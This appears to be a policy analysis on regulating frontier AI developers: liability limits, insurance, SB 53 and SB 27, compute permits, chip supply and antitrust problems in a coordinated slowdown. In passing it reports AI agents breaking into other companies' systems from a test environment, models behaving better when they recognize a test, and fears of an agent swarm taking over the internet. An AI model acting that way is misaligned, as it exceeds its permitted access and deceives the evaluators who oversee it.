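Suppose the same developer plans a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion (0.001 × $10 trillion). But a court can take no more than the $100 billion the developer owns, so its expected liability is at most $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion), or 1% of the expected harm. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore be well worth it for the public, but would cost the developer's shareholders more than it saved them. Suing executives personally, as Florida is doing, may make them more careful, but they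 have even less money than the developer. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit.

The arithmetic is correct, but the problem may arise less often than the argument implies. Many precautions prevent small accidents as well as large ones. A developer that secures its test environments to avoid a $50 million claim also makes it harder for a far more dangerous model to escape. The gap is widest for delaying a release and for precautions that only matter in a catastrophe.

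One reply is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has to price the danger before the release, and it can inspect the developer or refuse to cover it. With $1 trillion of required cover, the expected payout would rise to $1 billion, ten times the developer's own expected liability but still only a tenth of the expected harm. That much cover may not be available, since in 2024 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had about $700 billion of capital for all disasters combined. American nuclear plants also have to carry insurance, but together they and their insurers cover only about $16 billion per accident, and Congress has capped their liability at that level. Insurers would also have little history to help them estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they could set a premium far too low or high enough to stop the release.

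The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. If a developer's carelessness caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the risk of that catastrophe. The developer would then pay while it still had the money, which it might not after a real catastrophe.

In the example, expected liability falls $9.9 billion short of the expected harm. If the release also has a one-in-five chance of causing a small accident of this kind, punitive damages of $49.5 billion would close the gap. If the chance is one in ten, the damages would have to be $99 billion, which is nearly everything the developer owns. If it is one in a hundred, the developer could not pay a large enough award. The method therefore works only when near misses are much more common than catastrophes and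 somebody notices them.

American courts would probably refuse to award such sums under current law. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that led to $50 million in compensation would usually support less than $500 million in punitive damages. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. In 2006 Florida's highest court upheld the rejection of a $145 billion punitive award against cigarette companies, which had caused actual deaths on a huge scale. A near miss normally gives nobody grounds to sue for damages.

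State attorneys general can sue in more situations, because consumer protection laws often let them seek penalties and court orders even when no one has been injured. The October complaints against OpenAI cite its admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warn of agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa has made a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If a court allows that claim, Iowa could challenge how a developer tests its models without waiting for a more serious accident.

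## Which regulatory tools could be used on AI developers?

Most lawsuits begin only after an injury. Legislators can act earlier by requiring developers to publish what they know about their models, wait for approval, pay a tax on computation or use fewer chips. Governments have tried a version of each on cigarettes or fossil fuels.

### The California Report's case for disclosure

In the report that California's governor requested after vetoing SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues argue mainly for disclosure. They begin by noting that developers share little of what they know about their models. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about how their models affect the public.

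Governments need not wait for a harm to happen, in their view, because history and simulations also count as evidence. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They drew on three main histories:

- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and later users inherited the security flaws. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count connected machines, spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Safety is cheaper to build in early.
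- **Tobacco.** If cigarette companies had disclosed what they knew, smokers could have made an informed choice and the companies could have avoided costly lawsuits.
- **Oil.** Independent assessors could have checked the industry's climate forecasts and given governments the evidence sooner.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should "trust but verify". Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, and outsiders would check them. Many companies' terms of service forbid outside testing, so independent researchers would need legal protection from bans and lawsuits. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers will compete to have the best safety record once customers can compare verified records.

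The report states that AI companies do not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Many developers have called for transparency, and many have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities that would trigger extra precautions. Some commenters on a draft still thought the comparison unfair because AI companies cooperate more. But the argument doesn't depend on bad motives, since even an honest developer with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favorably.

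The history of tobacco and fossil fuels supports disclosure rules less than it seems to, because governments already had good evidence from outside both industries. Doll and Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer, did not work for a cigarette company. Academic climate models were about as accurate as Exxon's, and a panel of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. Politicians still waited, so earlier disclosure might not have brought the laws forward by much. Disclosure would add more for AI. Nobody can test a model that exists only on its developer's computers without the developer's help, whereas doctors could study smokers without Philip Morris's permission.

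Published measurements can also be misleading. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission reported the tar and nicotine that smoking machines drew from each brand. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in their filters, which diluted the smoke in the machine. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, so "light" cigarettes were about as deadly as the rest. Similarly, AI models can often recognize a test and might behave better during it than in use. Inspectors therefore need the power to design their own tests.

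### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 adopts key elements of the report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Duty | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
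| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly and publish major changes within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

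The incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Bommasani and colleagues warn that people often ignore even compulsory reporting systems, such as the US system for bad reactions to vaccines.

Each developer writes its own framework, and the law lets the state fine developers that violate theirs. No such law backed the cigarette companies' 1954 promise to put health first. However, a developer can avoid fines by promising little, or by replacing its framework with a weaker one and publishing a justification.

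The fines are small. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, lists a maximum of $1 million per violation, which a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in within an hour. The law is likely to work mainly through embarrassment and through injury suits in which lawyers use a developer's breach of its framework as evidence.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, gave CBS an interview about what the company knew. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and CBS held the interview back for months because it feared a lawsuit. Under SB 53, a developer may not stop safety staff from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

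These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A contractor who found a problem, or an employee who went to a journalist, would have to rely on other laws. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider covering contractors too.

Trade secrets limit what the public can learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open inspection in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. SB 53 allows redactions for similar reasons, although developers must keep the full documents for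 five years.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since volunteered further figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations the same access as its own risk assessors. SB 53 doesn't require any of this, so Anthropic could stop at any time.

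### Premarket review of tobacco

Unlike disclosure, premarket review lets a regulator decide whether a company can sell a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power to do so. Congress granted that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009.

The act treats a tobacco product as new if it was not on the American market on February 15, 2007. The maker of a new product has to show that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to the product from something worse against the people who might take up nicotine because of it. Products that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market have an easier route.

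Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 need no review, so Marlboro stayed in the shops, while a less harmful new product had to pass review before it could be sold. The act also forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes or to reduce their nicotine to zero.

Companies that had launched products after the 2007 date could keep selling them if they filed an equivalence report by March 22, 2011, and they filed thousands. The FDA decided none of them until June 2013. The delay helped companies whose cigarettes were already on sale and hurt those that had to wait for permission to launch. The agency had to hire scientists and work out what an application should contain. Money was not the main problem, because tobacco companies pay for the FDA's tobacco work through fees.

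E-cigarettes came under the same rules in 2016. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied to sell about 6.5 million products. The FDA rejected most of them and had authorized only 39 by July 2025. Meanwhile, shops openly sold thousands of unauthorized vapes, many from China.

Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the 2009 act, while rivals such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for smaller companies to win customers from the leader, so critics nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris said it wanted clear, uniform standards, including rules for less harmful products. It probably also wanted to look respectable after the lawsuits. Health campaigners, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, also backed the bill.

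### What would a regulator review at an AI company?

An exemption for AI models already on sale would favor today's leading developers in the same way. It could also keep an older model with weak safeguards on the market while a safer replacement waited for approval. An equivalence route would spare developers a full review for every minor update. But a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so a regulator would have to test the updated model even if the changes were small.

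Legislators would also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. The tobacco act requires the company to justify the sale, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to justify a ban in court. Yandell Henderson and the health officials disagreed about this question in 1925, over leaded gasoline. The burden of proof matters more when the science is immature, because whoever carries it will often fail to meet it.

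The tobacco act applies at the point of sale, which makes sense because unsold cigarettes harm nobody. An AI model can do harm before its release, so a review just before release would come too late to prevent that harm. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems from inside a test environment. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model, and developers use such models to help build the next ones.

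A regulator could instead review a model before the developer starts using it internally. By then the regulator could test the model itself, whereas before training it could review only a plan. Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules already govern research inside laboratories, whether or not anyone releases the results. But developers learn about a model partly by using it, so a strict rule would need exceptions for safety testing. Inspectors would have to check that developers did not use these exceptions for ordinary work.

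A California bill, SB 27, would restrict developers' internal use of their AI models without requiring approval. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 8, 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a very large developer would have to wait for a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate AI research. The developer could still test and sell the model during the wait. The public would get the model before the company's own researchers could use it fully, the reverse of premarket review. The bill aims to slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

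Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they point out several ways around it. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with smaller models. Startups could use a new model for AI research during the wait, and their results might reach its developer. Independent checks of the developers' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the bill's main limits. The bill also does not yet specify how long the wait would be.

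### Taxes and tradable permits for computation

Cigarette taxes made smokers buy less, and carbon permits made some factories cut emissions. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a similar permit system for computation, which cloud companies already measure to bill their customers.

Under a cap-and-trade system, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computation used for them. Developers would need tradable permits for those runs. Independent evaluators would score each developer's safeguards, and developers with better scores would need fewer permits. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

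Suppose a regulator gives two developers three permits each, with each permit normally covering 10²⁶ operations. The careful developer needs only 0.75 permits per 10²⁶ operations, so it can train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The careless developer needs 1.5, which limits it to 2 × 10²⁶. If it matched its rival's safeguards, it could double its training run without buying another permit.

If both developers were careful, they would use 8 × 10²⁶ operations in total, although the regulator issued only six permits. The cap therefore limits risk as the evaluators score it, so developers would have a strong incentive to influence the scores.

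Christoph acknowledges that computation is not itself a harm, that developers could split their training runs to stay below a threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. Christoph also notes that emissions covered by the European carbon scheme have fallen by about 47%, but the measured effect of the scheme itself was only a small part of that fall.

A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap on computation allows the equivalent of six times as much after one year and 36 times as much after two. A cap on carbon dioxide emissions doesn't loosen in this way, because a tonne emitted next year warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted this year.

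A fixed cap on computation would still slow developers. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that the computation used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that is a 24-fold increase (4 × 6). A cap that stopped the growth in computation would leave only the sixfold gain.

To stop that as well, the regulator would have to shrink the cap by five-sixths every year, or about 14% a month. The European Union's emissions cap currently shrinks by about 4% a year. A tax would likewise have to make computation six times as expensive within a year just to keep the cost of training an equally capable model from falling.

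The sixfold figure is an estimate and may not hold. Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so a limit on their experiments could also slow the gains in efficiency. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Developers would disclose how they divide their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15% could go to research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that imposing this cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. SB 27 would also cap the share but doesn't yet specify a percentage.

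A cap on the share of computing power that a developer spends on making models more capable has the same flaw as the old limits on the average amount of lead in a gallon of gasoline, because the total can keep growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, that share is 64%. If the developer owns a million chips, the 15% cap cuts the number used for such research from 640,000 to 150,000. But if the developer doubles its stock of chips every year, the number will be back at 640,000 in about two years. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of chips instead of the percentage.

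### Where should the threshold be?

A compute threshold is easier to administer than a permit system because it only determines which developers and models a law covers. The thresholds in the main examples differ by a factor of ten.

| Law or bill | Training computation | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | None, and regulators can add smaller models |
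| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| California's SB 27 | 10²⁵ operations | More than $1 billion spent on frontier research in a year |

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that SB 53 sets as its threshold. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained at least one larger model, but it doesn't require release reports for the smaller ones. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less open developer might not.

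As training becomes more efficient, more models fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025 could be matched with about 10²⁵ by the start of 2027. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

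A lower threshold covers more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favor rich ones, since he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a threshold near 10²⁷ would exclude most of Anthropic's models. Legislators can protect startups more directly by adding a revenue or spending test, as both California measures do.

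Bommasani and colleagues recommend using computation only as an easy first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do and data on how many people use it. Those measures track the danger more directly, but they become available only after training or release, when it is too late for some precautions.

Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on loss. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so this measure reflects progress that a count of operations does not. But it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, and a developer could shift its effort there.

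### Limiting the supply of chips

Most climate policies aim to reduce demand for fossil fuels, but some governments have limited extraction. France stopped issuing new exploration permits in 2017 and plans to end oil and gas production by 2040. Denmark ended new licensing rounds in 2020 and plans to stop production by 2050. Both countries produce only a small share of the world's oil, so other producers can easily replace their output.

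Suppose a country leaves 100 barrels in the ground, which raises the world price slightly. For every barrel that buyers then give up, other producers might sell an extra 1.5. The world would burn 40 fewer barrels, and other producers would supply the remaining 60.

Limits on production have more effect in a country that produces a lot, but its government also faces more pressure to relax them. In 2016 China limited its coal mines to 276 working days a year, mainly to raise low coal prices. Prices roughly doubled by November, and the government relaxed the limit.

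Advanced chips are easier to control than oil. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. New factories take years to build, which limits how quickly other chipmakers could replace any chips withheld. If they could replace a fifth, withholding 100 chips would leave developers with 80 fewer. Governments could cap sales, register each large shipment, or license data centers above a certain size. Export controls already restrict which countries can buy the best chips, but no American law limits how many an American developer may own.

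Chips also last for years, whereas oil can be burned only once. Even a complete halt to chip sales would leave developers with the data centers they already have. Developers use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, so a limit on sales alone would make AI more expensive for hospitals as well as for research teams.

Small training runs are also hard to find. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match the result with about 5,400 chips a year later, and 900 a year after that. Inspectors could easily miss 900 chips, even though they can hardly miss a data center with 32,000.

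*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, raised this concern about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's description covered only most of Anthropic's models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers also need many more chips for experiments and for running AI agents than for a single training run, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on chips would therefore be better at restraining a large research program than at stopping a small group from copying last year's model.

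## What happens when competitors try to hold back together?

Companies can also agree to restrain themselves before any regulator caps their computation or chips. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to push ahead or hold back. If both push ahead, each earns 4. If both hold back, each earns 6, because neither has to spend money keeping up with the other. If only one pushes ahead, it earns 8 and the other earns 2.

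This is another prisoner's dilemma, because pushing ahead earns a company an extra 2 whatever its rival does (8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, 4 instead of 2 if it doesn't). A penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice. With a penalty of 3, for example, pushing ahead earns 5 instead of 6, or 1 instead of 2. The penalty has to be larger if companies can hide what they do. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

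Rivals that compete year after year can also punish each other. A company that breaks the agreement earns 2 more in the first year. If its rival then stops holding back for good, the company earns 4 instead of 6 in every later year. A patient company would keep the agreement if its rival would notice a breach quickly and the gain from cheating would be temporary. AI developers may doubt that the gain would be temporary, because a developer whose models help to build their successors might expect a lead of a few months to become permanent.

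These payoffs count only the competitors' profits, not the effects on everyone else. Two shops that agree to stop cutting prices are also holding back, and their customers pay more as a result. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, therefore forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as automatically illegal. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

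### The cigarette companies leave television

Commercials could win smokers from rival brands, so no cigarette company wanted to leave television while the others stayed. From mid-1967, however, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations that carried cigarette commercials to broadcast anti-smoking messages too, about one for every three commercials. By 1969 the FCC was threatening to ban cigarette commercials from the air.

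That July, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American cigarette manufacturers would together stop advertising on television and radio. They would stop on December 31 if the broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies also asked for protection from antitrust law. If broadcasters sued them for collusion and won, the broadcasters could collect three times their losses. Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from cigarette advertising and had proposed a three-year phase-out. Their trade association was determined to fight any antitrust exemption.

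Congress instead banned cigarette commercials starting in January 1971. Each company could obey the law on its own, so the companies needed neither an agreement nor an antitrust exemption. The law also prevented any company from gaining an advantage by returning to television while its rivals stayed away.

Economists disagree about who benefited from the 1971 ban on cigarette advertising on television. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several indirect measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that it had made the companies compete less. *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior* (Gallet, 1999) used a model of supply and demand and also found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban. Both studies compare one industry before and after the ban, so other changes around 1971 could have affected the results.

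The ban made it harder to launch a new brand, because companies could no longer introduce one to millions of viewers in an evening. But six companies had dominated the market since the 1930s, so there were few new companies for the ban to keep out. The effect on profits is disputed. Mitchell and Mulherin argued in 1988 that the ban had benefited the cigarette companies, and Johnson and others challenged that conclusion in 1991. The companies moved tens of millions of dollars from television into print advertising, and later shifted more of their budgets into sponsorship and branded T-shirts and caps, according to the FTC's *Advertising, Marketing and Antitrust Issues in the Global Tobacco Settlement* (1998).

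The ban's direct effect on smoking was probably small. Gallet found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes, either before or after 1971. Britain banned cigarette commercials from television in 1965, and sales there dipped and then reached new highs. Weaker competition may have reduced smoking indirectly, by making cigarettes more expensive. At the usual price elasticity of −0.4, a 5% price increase would cut sales by about 2%. So an agreement that costs consumers money can improve their health if the product is harmful enough.

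The ban also removed most of the anti-smoking messages, because stations no longer had any cigarette commercials to balance. Time magazine suggested then that this prospect had helped persuade the companies to leave the air. Cigarette sales per American adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970, while the messages were on the air, and rose by about 4% over the next three years. Taxes also affected sales, since states were raising cigarette taxes in the late 1960s and inflation eroded those taxes in the 1970s. But the timing suggests that the anti-smoking messages were effective, and that the companies got rid of them by giving up advertising of doubtful value to the industry as a whole.

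### The agreement to stop mentioning tar

An earlier agreement had stopped cigarette companies from competing over health. Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues in the working paper *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985) that this competition had been useful to smokers.

The tobacco industry wanted smokers to forget about cancer, but a single company could gain by reminding them if it also suggested that its own brand was less dangerous. Suppose a company with 10 of the market's 100 smokers runs an advertisement about tar that frightens 2% of all smokers into quitting and persuades 5% of its rivals' remaining customers to switch. The company loses 0.2 customers and gains 4.4, while the market shrinks by 2. If the company had started with 60 customers, it would have lost 1.2 and gained only about 2. Small companies were therefore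 more likely to raise the subject, and the industry had trouble keeping them quiet without the government's help.

Calfee finds that cigarette companies alarmed each other's customers with health advertising. From 1952 to 1954, this advertising helped cause the steepest fall in sales between the Great Depression and 1983, when the federal cigarette tax doubled. After the 1950s fall, the FTC introduced guidelines that ended nearly all health claims in cigarette advertising.

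Companies soon began to compete over tar instead, and from 1957 to 1960 the FTC mostly tolerated it. In those three years the average tar and nicotine in the cigarettes Americans bought fell by more than a third. In 1960 the FTC arranged an industry-wide agreement to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels, and the levels then fell much more slowly. The decline sped up again after the FTC reversed its policy in the late 1960s.

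The FTC had a reasonable motive, because advertising a cigarette as low in tar implied that it was safer, and nobody had proved that. "Light" cigarettes later failed to save lives, which supports the agency's caution. Calfee may therefore exaggerate how much safer the competition made cigarettes. His stronger point is that the advertisements kept reminding smokers of the danger until the 1960 agreement ended those advertisements.

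AI developers could make the same mistake with a common safety standard if they agree not to exceed it, or not to criticize each other's safety records. They would then lose a commercial reason to improve. A standard that only sets a minimum avoids this problem, because a developer can still do better and tell customers that a rival's model failed a test.

### The exemption of 1997

In June 1997 cigarette companies and state attorneys general proposed a national settlement, which Congress never enacted. It would have exempted the companies from antitrust laws so that they could "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to reduce underage smoking. In March 1998 the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told senators that the companies had not shown a need for any exemption.

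Pitofsky asked whether the companies had to work together on each part of the settlement or could comply alone. The companies said they might have to agree on how to pass their yearly payments on to smokers. The FTC answered that Congress could require this in the law, and that companies would raise their prices anyway. The companies also wanted to divide the payments according to sales, but a neutral third party could do that calculation. They wanted to act together against shops that sold cigarettes to children, but each manufacturer could stop supplying those shops on its own, and states could cancel the shops' licenses.

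The exemption's broad wording worried the FTC most. One aim of the settlement was to discourage teenagers from smoking by raising prices, so the companies might have claimed that the exemption allowed them to fix prices. Even a limited discussion could let them signal their intentions to one another. The Justice Department would have had to approve their plans, but not each action they took under an approved plan. FTC staff estimated that the companies would keep about two-thirds of the financial gains from any closer coordination, and governments would get the rest.

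Later in 1998, the cigarette companies signed a settlement with 46 states that contained no antitrust exemption, and they still raised their prices almost immediately. Cigarette wholesalers sued, alleging that the settlement had created a cartel. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation but dismissed the case, because companies may negotiate jointly with governments. AI developers could likewise lobby together for a law that slows them all, but this protection would not cover a private deal to slow down while they waited for the law.

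### Carmakers and banks

Some agreements that sounded technical or public-spirited have helped companies avoid cleaning up their products. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced pollution from cars. They shared their patents, which gave each company less reason to invent a better device first, and they agreed not to install devices before certain dates.

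California's law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the federal case in 1969 without admitting guilt and promised not to conspire over pollution controls.

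German carmakers did something similar with diesel engines, which can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of the urea tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company then knew that its rivals would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

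Rewarding the first company to confess makes secret agreements between competitors risky. Such rewards could also expose AI developers that publicly promised to test their models thoroughly but privately agreed with each other to do only the minimum.

Companies that do more than the law requires can also face antitrust investigations. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter limits on greenhouse gases than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had colluded, and closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. The inquiry had a weaker basis than the 1969 case because the carmakers had negotiated with a regulator and had not agreed to withhold a better product.

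Banks had less protection. In 2021 they formed the UN-sponsored Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Republican attorneys general began investigating six large American banks over the alliance in 2022. The biggest American banks left around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

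No court had found that the alliance broke the law. Its members could earn money by lending to oil companies, and they faced no penalty for leaving. In the two-firm example, a firm already gained an extra 2 by pushing ahead. The legal threats made holding back even less attractive, so the agreement became harder to sustain.

### The proposal to pace AI

By September 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, and on September 12 he set out a plan for pacing development.

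In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He believed they could learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

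The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside inspectors the same kind of continuing access as its employees. They check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, including before a model is finished. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
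- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators matter in the two-firm example because a penalty deters a company only if it might get caught. The evaluators have offices, badges and company laptops, so they could notice an undeclared training run that no customer would see. Similarly, banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

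Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By that night, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed too (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of these developers, so it could lose sales if they slowed down and would gain nothing from an agreement between them to hold back.

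ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, points out that any developer could slow down alone. But falling behind was costly for Anthropic and OpenAI because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 to do so. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

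### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

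His administration also dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360 described the requested exemption as broad. Earlier in the year, before the public argument over pacing, senators had secured a narrower one for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No exemption had become law by early December.

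The suspicion has some basis, because if every developer slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. But some of the other companies that backed the proposal were behind, and a company that is behind usually wants time to catch up. Amodei's proposal also included outside inspectors and government supervision, so it was more than a private agreement between competitors.

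On September 29 Trump invited AI executives to the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to study the auditor's reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

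These promises concern safety checks and don't limit how fast a company improves its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. He said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On the same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

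In terms of the two-firm example, the accord makes it easier to see what a company is doing but adds no penalty for pushing ahead. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. An auditor's report to the board could still be useful if it made directors personally aware of a danger, because injured people could later use the report in court. But Britain's voluntary agreements with cigarette companies achieved little.

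### The lawsuit and the experts

Four consumers had already filed their antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against the developers on September 18. They allege that a coordinated slowdown could harm people who pay for chatbots, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A subscriber who pays the same monthly fee for slower improvements gets less for the money.

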